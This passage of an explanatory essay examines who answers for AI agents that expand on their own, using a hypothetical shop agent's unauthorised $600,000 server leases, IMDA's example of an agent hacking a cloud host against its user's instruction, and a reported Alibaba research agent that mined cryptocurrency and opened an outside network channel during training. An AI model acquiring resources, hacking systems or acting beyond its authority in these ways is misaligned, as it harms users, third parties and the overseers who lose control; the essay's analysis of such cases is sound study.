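# Who is responsible when an AI system expands on its own

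## What it means for an AI system to expand on its own, and who could answer for it

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes a goal, plans steps and acts through tools such as a browser, a server or a payment account. Because agents can open accounts, spend money and accept terms, they can acquire computing power, funds and contracts. This expansion is directed if a human ordered it, and self-directed if the system chose it and no human ordered it. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much that difference should change who bears the losses, keeps the profits and deserves the blame.

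Suppose a woman gives an agent a budget of $10,000 and tells it to grow her online shop. The agent adds products and buys advertising, as she expected. It also signs $600,000 of server leases, which nobody asked it to do, and uses the servers to run a much bigger business. That business earns $150,000 before she finds out and stops it. Even if all of that money goes to the companies that leased out the servers, they are still $450,000 short.

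Four candidates could answer for the $450,000. The developer trained the model or built the agent. The deployer put the agent into operation under its own name, here as a subscription service for small shops. The user, the shop's owner, set the goal. The fourth candidate is the system itself. One company may fill several of these roles, and real supply chains have more of them. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than twenty members of the country's legal community to study the problem. The resulting discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), adds the firms that supply an agent's tools and the platforms on which others build agents. It also notes that developers have the most control over how a model behaves but know the least about how it will be used, while users know the task but have little control over the model.

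### Four degrees of human direction

In the simplest case, the shop's owner tells the agent to lease the servers, and it does. IMDA argues that when an agent follows instructions like this, existing legal doctrines allow a court to "look through" the agent to the person who gave them.

In a less clear case, a human may set a goal and the agent may expand as a means to it. Suppose the owner had said "grow the shop" and named no limit. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) discusses a very similar instruction, borrowed from the technologist Mustafa Suleyman, to make $1 million on a retail web platform, starting from $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify the platform, customers or transactions, so the agent has to fill the gaps. Human agents have always had to do the same, and American agency law has rules for it, set out in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. An agent's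 authority extends to acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. The agent must interpret the instructions reasonably and must sometimes ask the principal to clarify them.

An agent may also expand outside its instructions or against them. In IMDA's main worked example, Alice tells her assistant to check with her before any purchase or other high-impact action, then asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The document holding her details is offline while its cloud host does maintenance. The agent hacks the host, which causes more downtime and exposes strangers' files, and thieves later use the leaked data. According to its reasoning log, the agent classed the hack as high-impact and would normally have consulted Alice, but she was asleep and the class might fill up. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026) describes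 a milder real case in Australia, where an agent allegedly hacked a booking system to get its user into a sold-out fitness class and bumped another customer.

In the most extreme case, nobody can stop the agent. The shop agent would reach that point if it copied itself onto the leased servers and paid for them out of its own sales, so that the owner's off switch did nothing. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* reports a scheme by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, modeled on medieval English animal law, that sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and by whether anyone can answer for them. It likens dangerous systems with an owner to dangerous dogs and those without one to wolves, and the three want governments to keep the ownerless systems away from anything they could damage. Matthew Lavy, who helped draft the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's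 *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding statement of English law from July 2026, is less worried about ownerless systems. He told the Law Gazette that in the real world there is always a user who decided to deploy the AI. He is right that somebody launched it, but that is little help to a lessor who cannot find out who it was.

How to classify the shop depends on what the $10,000 meant. The leases broke the agent's instructions if it was a ceiling, but were arguably a means to the goal if it was starting capital. A human manager who committed sixty times the budget without checking first would have trouble defending the starting-capital reading, and "budget" ordinarily means a ceiling, so the better view is that the agent went outside its instructions. But the owner never wrote that the $10,000 was a ceiling, and a good deal of litigation could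 depend on that omission.

### Four questions inside "who is responsible?"

Asking who caused the loss does not narrow the field much. Lawyers first ask whether the harm would have happened but for a person's conduct. The owner set the goal, the deployer gave the agent the means to sign contracts, the developer trained the model, and the lessors accepted a tiny shop's signature. If any one of them had not done so, the $450,000 loss would not have happened.

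Blame is narrower, since it usually requires that someone knew, chose or was careless. An owner who read the deployer's instructions and checked her account every week may deserve no blame, while a deployer that had watched earlier versions overspend and sold the product anyway deserves a lot. If every human took reasonable care, there may be nobody to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

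Liability is a legal duty to pay for or put right a harm, and it can exist without blame. A defendant can also be liable but too poor to pay the damages, or "judgment-proof", as a small shopkeeper facing a $450,000 claim may well be. Being accountable to a regulator doesn't settle who compensates the victim either. An overview in Solicitors Journal notes that Hong Kong's banking regulator holds boards and senior managers accountable for all AI-driven decisions, and warns against confusing that accountability with liability.

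The gains deserve more attention than they get. The $450,000 figure holds only if the earnings go to the lessors. If the owner could keep the $150,000 and disown the leases, the lessors would lose the full $600,000, and she would profit from conduct she says was not hers. Under agency law, a principal who knowingly keeps the benefit of a human agent's unauthorised deal generally ratifies it and takes on its burdens too. For losses nobody could foresee, IMDA suggests asking whether the parties who carry the risk also collect the benefits.

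### The legal routes from an act to a person

To hold anyone liable, a court has to attribute an act or a state of mind to them, which means treating it as theirs. It can do this in several ways, and the fact that the owner didn't order the expansion matters much more in some than in others.

Contract is the lessors' most direct route, because the leases entitle them to rent. A machine can make a binding contract, as English law has accepted since at least *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking*, a 1971 case about a car park's ticket machine. In the United States, under the E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent" made it. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) notes that this applies only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". A court could find actual authority if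 the owner expressly or impliedly allowed the leases, or apparent authority if her words or conduct led the lessors reasonably to believe that she had. A private spending cap defeats actual authority, but not apparent authority if she gave the agent a business account in the shop's name and the lessors never heard of the cap.

She might argue instead that the leases were an obvious mistake. The leading case on automated mistakes, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), would give her only limited help. After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs swapped coins at about 250 times the market rate, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held the trades binding. The majority looked at what the programmer on the winning side had known when writing the program. The dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader, knowing the circumstances, would have seen a gross error. IMDA leaves open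 whether the majority's test suits agents, which may make choices that no programmer considered.

Contracts between the owner, the deployer and the developer often decide in advance which of them bears a loss. IMDA's group worried that each firm would disclaim risk to the next until the consumer bore all of it. The lessors are not parties to these contracts and ordinarily cannot enforce them.

Vicarious liability is one party's liability for a wrong done by another, such as an employer's liability for an employee acting within the scope of the job. It seems to suit AI agents, and Baker McKenzie cites it as one reason to expect US courts to look to the people and companies behind an agent. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes a different view of English law. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce reasons that a party can be vicariously liable only for another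 legal person who is itself liable, and an AI system is not a legal person. An employer can still be liable for an employee who carelessly misuses AI. A party with a duty it cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely, will also probably be liable when an AI causes the harm it had to prevent, even if it was not negligent in using the AI. Neither rule helps the lessors, because the shop has no employee in the example and owed them no such duty. It is also unclear who the employer would be. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that trainers, hosts, application developers and users jointly shape what an agent does, whereas agency law assumes one principal and one agent.

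Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused a loss that was not too remote. An agent's surprising behaviour often won't defeat a claim, because courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone foresaw how it would come about. IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. Its deployer could certainly have imagined financial loss, even if it may never have imagined theft. Unpaid suppliers are similarly foreseeable, since they are a common result of a business growing too fast.

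Proving a lack of care is harder. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a thoroughly tested household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover. The injury was probably foreseeable, but if the makers took every reasonable precaution, they broke no duty and owe no compensation. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks careless users are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. It thinks makers of general-purpose models are less likely to be liable when the harm comes from downstream uses they could not foresee.

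The lessors also suffered pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property, and courts are slower to compensate it in negligence. If the lessors provided $600,000 of capacity to a shop with a $10,000 budget without a credit check, a court could also reduce any award because of their contributory negligence.

Strict liability does not depend on a failure of care, so who chose the leases hardly affects who pays. The classic English case, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), concerned a reservoir that burst into a neighbour's mine. Some of IMDA's members saw a useful analogy with an agent that escapes its instructions, while others were reluctant to call agents dangerous things. They also disagreed about whether strict liability is fair. It treats a deployer that tested its agent the same as one that did not, but the careful deployer also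 went ahead knowing that agents are unpredictable. Ryan Calo, a law professor whom Axios interviewed, thinks US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

Product liability, which covers harm from defective products, is the most common strict liability regime. According to SCL, Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 typically covers AI only when it is part of a tangible product. The Act compensates for injury and damage to private property, but not for unpaid rent. The European Union's new directive extends product liability to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

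The absence of a human order matters most for offences that require intent. If the owner had ordered the agent to tell the lessors falsely that the shop had $2 million in the bank, a prosecutor would have an ordinary fraud case. But if the agent made up the lie while she slept, she lacked the necessary state of mind. The Law Commission discusses a similar problem under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, which covers false statements that someone makes knowingly or recklessly to induce investment. In its example, a company lets an AI system write to investors unsupervised, and the system learns to make false statements because they attract investment. The company did not know of any particular statement, so prosecutors would have to prove that it was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably, and they may fail. Gervais and Nay, whose argument the law firm Jones Walker summarises,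 think lawyers exaggerate this problem. They argue that courts never observe intent directly but infer it from conduct, and that courts also impute intent to companies, which have no minds. But the intent imputed to a company normally comes from a human who had it, and in the investor example no such human exists.

### Why the system is a thing and not a party

None of these routes makes the AI system itself responsible. To be a party, it would need legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. No AI system in England or the United States has it. The Law Commission therefore concludes that nobody can sue or prosecute an AI in England. The *Restatement* takes the same position for American agency law, describing computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", though Kolt points out that it qualifies this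 with the words "at present".

The law gives personality to things without minds, including companies, temples in India and a river in New Zealand, so the rule does not depend on whether machines have minds. The practical objection to holding the shop agent liable is that it owns nothing, so a judgment against it would be worth nothing to the lessors, and it is unclear what a fine would deter. Some scholars propose to change this by giving AI systems legal personality and assets of their own.

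A more modest idea is to apply the rules for human agents to the system by analogy, without giving it legal personality. That could help the owner avoid responsibility, because a principal is generally not bound by what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority. Simon Chesterman therefore argues, in a passage that Kolt quotes, that agency law stops being useful where AI systems become hardest to control. If the system is instead treated as the owner's instrument, it is harder for her to claim that someone else was responsible for the leases.

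A version of this problem arose in Roman law with slaves who ran businesses but were legally property. A master could give a slave a fund to manage, the *peculium*, and outsiders who dealt with the slave could sue the master. The master was fully liable for a transaction he had ordered, but only up to the fund's value for one the slave had made while managing the fund. Under these rules, a shop owner who ordered the leases would owe the whole $600,000, while one who had only handed over a budget would owe no more than the shop's account contained.

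## The argument that self-directed machines leave nobody responsible

The Roman rules set how much a master had to pay, whether or not he was at fault. Blame is harder to settle by rule. According to the best-known argument about blame and machines, there may be nobody who deserves blame when a learning system does harm.

*The responsibility gap*, a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias, starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for a machine. The manufacturer sets out what the machine will do, in a manual or by common understanding, and this gives the operator control. If a man burns his house down while using a candle properly, he is responsible because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Occasionally nobody has enough control. If a NASA technician steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes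 to arrive, Matthias thinks nobody is responsible and society bears the loss.

He expected learning machines to make such cases common. With one step added, his argument runs:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. Learning systems do some things that neither their makers nor their users can foresee or control.
3. The system itself is not a fit object of blame.
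4. So when a system does harm in this way, nobody is to blame.

This argument adds a claim about the machine itself. Matthias set aside the question of what the machine is because he thought the responsibility gap concerned only the humans around it.

Most of his paper describes a gradual loss of control. A conventional programmer writes every instruction and can find every mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large matrix of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so its maker can only test and observe it. A system that uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, keeps changing after it is deployed, and its mistakes are part of how it learns. An agent also acts out of its maker's sight.

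His example closest to the shop is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at considerable financial cost. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but it could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible.

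Many of today's agents run on models that stop learning before release, so a developer can test the same model that customers will use. But an agent's behaviour also depends on the instructions, web pages and error messages it encounters, and nobody can test all of those.

### Why not blame the machine?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow makes the claim that Matthias had left aside. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have signalled their surrender. The aircraft has not misidentified them, and it has reasons for bombing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too much of a burden. Sparrow asks who should be tried for the war crime.

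Sparrow thinks the programmers have two defences. They may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted that risk. And a system that learns from experience may make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer is a better candidate, since an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land off target. But he thinks this comparison works only if "autonomous" just means unpredictable. If the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the officer would be punished for a decision he did not control.

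As for the aircraft, Sparrow argues that it makes sense to hold something responsible only if we can imagine punishing or rewarding it. To be punished, the machine would have to suffer in a way that would move us to sympathy and, if it turned out to be innocent, leave us owing it compensation. Destroying the aircraft would not punish it in this sense. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too young to be held responsible for what they do.

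Sparrow concludes that armies should not use these weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. Commerce has no such rule. Firms fail every day and leave creditors unpaid through nobody's fault, and few people think this makes trade unethical. Applied to the shop, his argument is at most a reason for caution.

This argument does make responsibility depend on whether the expansion was directed or self-directed. For Sparrow, an autonomous agent's acts come from its own goals, and to that extent nobody else is responsible for them. The owner is therefore responsible for the leases if she ordered them, but not if the agent chose them for goals of its own. The shop agent chose only the means, since it leased the servers to grow the shop, which was the owner's goal. Its case is closer to that of a stray shell, where the person who ordered the firing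 is still responsible, than to that of a grown child.

Marc Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, a 2025 defence of the gap, is even stricter about autonomy. He says a robot was not truly autonomous if anyone can prove that a manufacturer had some input into what it did. He adds that nobody has yet built a robot that makes its own decisions in this sense. This definition protects the argument but stops it from applying to the shop agent, since a developer trained the agent, a deployer equipped it and the owner told it what to aim for.

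Another reply to the argument is that some machines are fit to bear responsibility. John Danaher reports in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that the philosopher Christian List compares some AI systems to group agents and would attribute a form of moral and legal responsibility to these systems. The comparison is awkward for Sparrow, because people routinely hold companies responsible even though companies cannot suffer. But unlike the shop agent, a company has managers who can understand why a court ruled against it and shareholders who lose money when it pays.

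Blaming a company doesn't always satisfy people either. Danaher observes in an earlier paper, *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), that after the 2008 financial crisis many people called for individual bankers and chief executives to be punished, and fines for their companies were not enough for them.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues propose dropping the question of what the machine really is. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can separate, so a community could make an AI system subject to sanctions without deciding whether it is conscious. The lessors would then have something to sue, but they would have something to blame only if blame is no more than a social sanction, which is roughly how Leibo and colleagues understand moral talk.

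### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A driver who falls asleep has no control over the car when it crashes. People blame him anyway if he knew he was exhausted when he set out. Philosophers call this tracing, and it is the most natural reply to Matthias. The owner chose to run the agent, the deployer chose to let it sign contracts, and the developer chose to release it, and all three were in control when they made those choices.

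Some philosophers still hold that responsibility requires control, but they count control over a risk as enough. The owner controlled whether to run a program that could make binding commitments for her shop, so she controlled a risk, even though she did not control whether the agent leased servers from any particular company. On this view, others may ask her to justify taking that risk. Whether she also deserves blame depends on what she knew about it and what she did to limit it.

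Matthias partly anticipated this objection. He allowed in a footnote that the lift maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the danger, but he called that a different point and added that there may be no safe alternative. He thought society could not do without learning systems for tasks such as planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis. But a small shop can use an agent that asks for approval before signing anything large, or use no agent at all. Matthias also thought human checking would often be self-defeating, since a diagnostic machine for places without experts is no use if it needs an expert beside it. That objection has some force against checking thousands of small purchases a day, but very little against checking a set of leases worth sixty times the budget.

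Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises him, either we can trace responsibility for the harm to a human, who is then responsible, or we cannot, in which case nobody is a fitting target and the demand for one is mistaken. Neither case leaves a gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) reach a similar view in *The risks of autonomous machines*. They think some of these harms are blameless and the rest are indirectly the fault of designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators.

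The argument is persuasive when everyone took proper care. It is less persuasive when a dozen people were each slightly careless, because things went wrong through their bad conduct, even if nobody's share amounts to much. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and companies produced this "problem of many hands" long before machine learning, and that AI adds new versions of it.

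Peter Königs, as Champagne reports him, takes a middle position. He accepts that responsibility gaps may occur, but only where the harm was not due to carelessness or malice, and he thinks we need not worry much about them. Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, as a calamity is, and that nobody can "foresee and limit" what a truly autonomous machine will do. The definition does not show how bad a gap is, and the claim about foresight applies only to machines that are autonomous in Champagne's strict sense. The shop agent is not, so Königs has the stronger argument about present agents.

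Königs does see one serious worry, that people who escape responsibility have less reason to prevent harm. For financial losses, strict liability can provide much of that incentive.

Others object to the claim that blame requires knowledge and control. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) cite evidence from cognitive science that individual humans often have trouble meeting these conditions too. If Matthias's standard were strict enough to excuse everyone around the shop agent, it might also excuse many people we blame every day. The owner of an ordinary shop doesn't know everything her manager does, but we don't usually treat that as a complete excuse.

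Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could also volunteer to write a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous machine does. Danaher considers a compulsory version, in which the senior managers of a robot company answer for its products as military commanders answer for their troops. He thinks this would encourage caution and features such as off switches. A deployer that promised to answer for everything its agent signed would owe the lessors money and an explanation. But a promise doesn't make a careful person careless, so it fills the gap in liability better than the gap in blame.

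### Could anyone have seen the leases coming?

Matthias's argument depends most heavily on the machine's behavior being unforeseeable, which is doubtful for expansion because researchers have predicted it. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that capable AI systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources. Without special precautions, he wrote, even a chess-playing robot would do so with no regard for anyone's safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* in 2012, arguing that an AI system could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, but that a few intermediate goals, including getting resources, would be useful for most final goals.

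Money and computing power make most goals easier to reach. A system that is good at planning will therefore tend to find plans that include getting more of them, even if nobody trained it to value them for their own sake. The exception is when something in its goals or surroundings makes those plans worse than the alternatives.

Both men were writing mainly about systems far more capable than any that existed. Their prediction is also conditional, since an agent with a short task or a firm spending limit may have no reason to expand. They didn't estimate how often agents would expand or how far, so nobody could have used the prediction to forecast $600,000 of server leases. But because they made it, nobody can excuse a shop agent's search for more servers as unimaginable.

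Whether that makes the leases foreseeable depends on how one describes them. Every deployer can foresee that its agent will do something surprising, so if that were enough, every deployer would be to blame for everything. Requiring a deployer to foresee that the agent will sign with a particular company in a particular week would be too strict, since nobody could predict that about a human manager either. The description "the agent will commit the shop to more than the owner meant to risk" falls between these two and is specific enough to act on, because a limit on commitments works whichever supplier the agent picks. A description seems narrow enough if someone could use it to decide what to do about the danger.

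Matthias would object that this kind of foresight is only statistical. He writes in another footnote that if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't usefully answer the question of responsibility. He is right that the figure would not have predicted the executive's wait. But a brewer who knows that one bottle in ten thousand bursts doesn't know which customer will lose an eye, and most people would still blame him if he could have prevented the injury with thicker glass.

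Foreseeing the type of harm is still not enough for blame. The person must also have failed to take a precaution that was worth taking. Surgeons foresee that some of their patients will die, but nobody blames a careful surgeon when a patient dies. For the shop agent, the obvious precaution is a limit, but a cap on the payment card would not stop leases that the lessors bill in arrears. The deployer would need to restrict what the agent can sign as well as what it can spend.

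How much each person ought to have known also differs. A developer of agents has every reason to know the prediction about resources and to test for it. A deployer should know at least what those tests found. Nobody can reasonably expect a shopkeeper to have read Omohundro, but she knows what $10,000 means to her business and can ask whether the product will keep to that amount. If the deployer told her plainly that the agent might overcommit and showed her where to set a limit, then Sparrow's point about programmers who warn the army applies, and much of the blame shifts to her.

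If the owner had ordered the leases herself, knowing that the shop could not pay, she would deserve blame for that decision. When the agent chooses them, she can be blamed at most for running it without a proper limit, which is carelessness and usually a lesser fault. Self-direction changes what people are to blame for, and often how much, but it does not clear them of blame.

The argument can hold in some cases. A deployer might test an agent for months and block it from signing contracts, only for the agent to find a supplier willing to treat a chat message as a binding order. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen that, nobody is to blame, as with the Law Commission's household robot. But such gaps in responsibility tend to close with experience, because once one agent has found the route, the next deployer who leaves it open has a much weaker excuse.

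### What else goes missing

Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* considers the cases that remain. He thinks compensation is the easier problem, because strict liability, vicarious liability or a public fund can provide it. His "retribution gap" arises when people want to punish a culprit but nobody deserves to be punished.

Danaher relies on psychology for the first half of his argument. People readily see events as the work of an agent, will punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off, and tend to set the punishment by what the wrongdoer deserves rather than by what would deter others. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look for culprits. Danaher doubts that robots can have the mental states that blame requires. Their designers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it, and any remaining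 blame may be spread thinly over a large team.

Danaher holds that retributive blame requires at least gross negligence, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. A deployer that forgot to limit what the agent could sign might therefore owe the lessors full compensation and still leave a retribution gap. He concedes that a strict believer in retribution should see nothing wrong here, because nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. He worries about how frustrated people may respond, such as by finding a scapegoat. He also warns that companies might make robots more humanlike so that the public blames the robots instead of the companies.

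*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the intuitions behind the desire to punish. If those intuitions are unreliable, governments have to manage the public's frustration, but nobody is obliged to find a culprit to satisfy it. The desire to punish is also probably weaker for most kinds of expansion than for Danaher's examples, which include a worker killed by a robot in a German car plant. For example, a lessor with unpaid invoices mostly wants the money.

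Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe four gaps, and only one of them, the culpability gap, is about having nobody to blame. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain to one another why they acted as they did. The shop's owner would face this gap if a lessor called to ask why she wanted so many servers and she could not say. A public accountability gap is the equivalent for public bodies. It would arise if a city council's agent had signed the leases and the council could not explain them to taxpayers.

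These gaps can occur separately. The agent in IMDA's hacking example left a log of its reasoning. If such a log is accurate, it provides much of the explanation but does not identify anyone to blame.

The fourth is an active responsibility gap, in which the people who design or use a system are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. This gap exists before anything has gone wrong. If the developer's engineers assume that spending limits are the deployer's job, and the deployer assumes that a well-made model will not overspend, nobody sets a limit. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the more easily people can avoid blame, the less likely they are to strive for safety, so a culpability gap could make this one worse.

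### Who earns the credit

The shop agent also built a business that earned $150,000. Sparrow says his argument about punishing machines applies to rewarding them too, so the agent cannot take the credit. Praise seems to require knowledge and control as much as blame does. If the owner can't be blamed for leases she knew nothing about, it is hard to see how she could be praised for the business that depended on them.

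In their 2021 paper *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, Danaher and fellow philosopher Sven Nyholm call the general problem the "achievement gap". As machines take over the difficult parts of a job, the human contribution may become too slight for the result to count as anyone's achievement. Danaher and Nyholm think this is a loss because achievement helps make work meaningful.

However, carelessness can make people blameworthy for something they never planned, and nothing comparable earns them credit for it. A farmer who carelessly leaves a gate open is to blame if his neighbour's cattle get out, but he deserves no credit if a prize bull wanders in through the same gate. A machine's self-direction should therefore reduce its owner's credit more than its owner's blame.

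The developer has a stronger claim to credit. IBM's engineers built the computer Deep Blue to win at chess, and they won praise when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, although none of them could have beaten him or predicted every move. A developer that trains an agent to grow businesses can likewise take some credit when one grows, even if the developer did not foresee how. But if it takes that credit, it can't excuse a foreseeable type of failure by saying that it didn't foresee the details.

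None of this determines who keeps the $150,000. People are often entitled to money they did nothing to earn, such as lottery winnings. The owner may have a good legal claim to the shop's income, but she cannot base it on any achievement of her own.

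## An Alibaba research agent that mined cryptocurrency unasked

The shop agent's server leases are invented, but a research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba has reported that a real agent mined cryptocurrency during training without being asked to. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by Weixun Wang and 89 co-authors, describes this in a short passage on safety. The report mostly explains how they built ROME, an open-source model for agents that write code and operate other software.

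Mining means running an enormous number of calculations to help maintain a cryptocurrency's shared ledger. The network pays the miner in new coins, which go to whatever address the mining software supplies. Anyone with the secret key to that address can spend them. Mining on rented processors often costs more than it earns, so thieves mine on other people's processors without permission.

### What the team found

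The team first noticed a problem early one morning, when the firewall protecting its training servers issued a burst of alerts. Some were for attempts to reach internal parts of the network, and others were for traffic that looked like mining. The team suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured setting, but the alerts recurred across different training runs with no clear pattern. The researchers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. They saw in the logs for those episodes that the agent itself had started the steps that led to the traffic.

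According to the team, the agent diverted processors from training to mining, which raised costs. It also opened a channel to an outside computer, which could have weakened the team's control over the server. Nobody prompted it to do either, and the tasks required neither. If this account is right, humans ordered only the training tasks, the system started mining on its own, and the Alibaba side paid for it.

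### "Instrumental side effects"

The team explained the behaviours only as "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use" under reinforcement learning. Journalists read more into this. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) said the agent "apparently decided on its own" that more computing resources and money would help it complete its tasks. TechRound reported that extra computing power and network access had improved the system's reward score. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked the event to the prediction that capable agents seek resources. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* was more careful. It treated the mining as a by-product of training, not a conscious decision, and noted that the trigger is unclear.

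Wang's team reports no rise in reward from the mining and quotes no reasoning by the agent about money. "Instrumental" can mean "useful for a goal", but a side effect does not normally serve one. The Block's reading also has a practical problem, because mining uses processing power and the team complains that it took capacity away from training. The coins could have helped only if the agent had some way to spend them, and the team describes none. Nobody told the agent to mine, but it is not clear that it was pursuing a goal by doing so.

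The passage also doesn't state how many processors the agent used, how long it used them, which currency it mined, or whether it produced any coins. A column in the Australian newspaper The Age, reposted as QOSHE's *The curious case of the AI bot that went rogue* (2026), cites the lack of detail as one reason for doubt and adds that neither the researchers nor Alibaba had answered requests for comment. OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling*, an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, lists the harm as economic. The entry is not independent confirmation, because its AI-generated reasoning is about other events.

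It is unclear which model was running. The press named ROME, and the team's references to reinforcement learning suggest the same. But the passage mentions only "the agent", and it appears in a chapter on training data. The team generated some of that data with other models, including Alibaba's larger Qwen3-Coder and Anthropic's Claude. If one of those was running, the model's developer might have been a different company from the one that paid.

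Some readers doubt that an agent was behind the mining. In *sfv's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, one commenter suggests that the agent may have installed a malicious software package. The commenter argues that a way into Alibaba's cloud from outside would be almost useless to an agent already there but very useful to a human intruder. The logs as the team describes them don't rule this out, since they could show the agent starting the installation either way. Malicious add-ons for AI systems can trick users into running mining software, according to a warning from the Chinese cybersecurity body CNCERT reported in *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026). If the agent installed a malicious package, a human did order the mining, though not one at Alibaba. The address that was to receive the coins would be good evidence of who ordered it, but the team doesn't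 disclose it.

After the story spread, a statement attributed to Alibaba appeared on X and gave a different explanation. It said that a model was assigned to investigate unusual processor use on a server and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. According to the statement, this happened inside an isolated test environment and affected nothing outside it. Wang's team had written that the behaviour went beyond the intended test environment. Either these are two different events or one of the accounts is wrong. If the statement describes the same event, the model may not have mined any cryptocurrency.

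### Why no claim arose

By the team's own account, Alibaba was the developer, deployer, user and victim. TechRound cites a Forbes remark that you cannot "cryptojack" yourself, since cryptojacking is the crime of mining on someone else's computers without permission. A company can't sue itself either. TechRound also reports that TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis firm, places responsibility on the humans who "design, deploy, authorize, or benefit from" AI systems. Here they were all on Alibaba's side, but in other cases they may be spread across several companies, and TRM's formula doesn't establish which company should pay first.

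In a hypothetical case where the mining uses capacity that costs $50,000 and produces coins worth $5,000, the net loss is $45,000, no matter who ends up with the coins.

### On the developer's own machines

A developer that owns the machines bears the $50,000 cost and gets the coins. The agent cannot own them because it has no legal personality, though Jack Clark describes a proposal to let very capable AI systems hold property. English courts have treated cryptocurrency as property since 2019, when the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce took the view that the owner is generally whoever lawfully gained control of the secret key. Here that is the developer, which runs the agent and can look for the key in the agent's files. If the agent has deleted the key, nobody can spend the coins and the developer has lost the full $50,000.

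These figures, including the company's $45,000 loss, would be the same if a human, such as the chief executive, had told the agent to mine.

If an employee had mined in secret, though, the company would have someone to pursue. The Age's column mentions people investigated, and sometimes fired, for mining at a Texas school district, a professional e-sports league and Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. Such an employer could generally take the coins and sue for the remaining $45,000, and could probably take the coins even if the mining had cost it nothing. In *Reading v Attorney-General* (1951), a British army sergeant in Egypt had earned about £20,000 by riding in uniform on smugglers' lorries so that the police would not search them. The Crown had lost nothing, but the House of Lords let it keep the money because he had earned it by misusing his position. When an agent mines on its own initiative,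 the developer has no employee to pursue and has to absorb the loss.

The coins might also be worth less to a company in mainland China. Commenters in sfv's thread, summarising articles by Chinese law firms, write that people there may hold bitcoin as virtual property but that courts often treat contracts involving it as invalid. They add that a company caught mining at scale risks fines and confiscation of its equipment. Wang's team also mentions "legal and reputational exposure". A regulator can act even if no private party was harmed, so a company that owns all the machines can still face legal risk.

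### On a customer's machines

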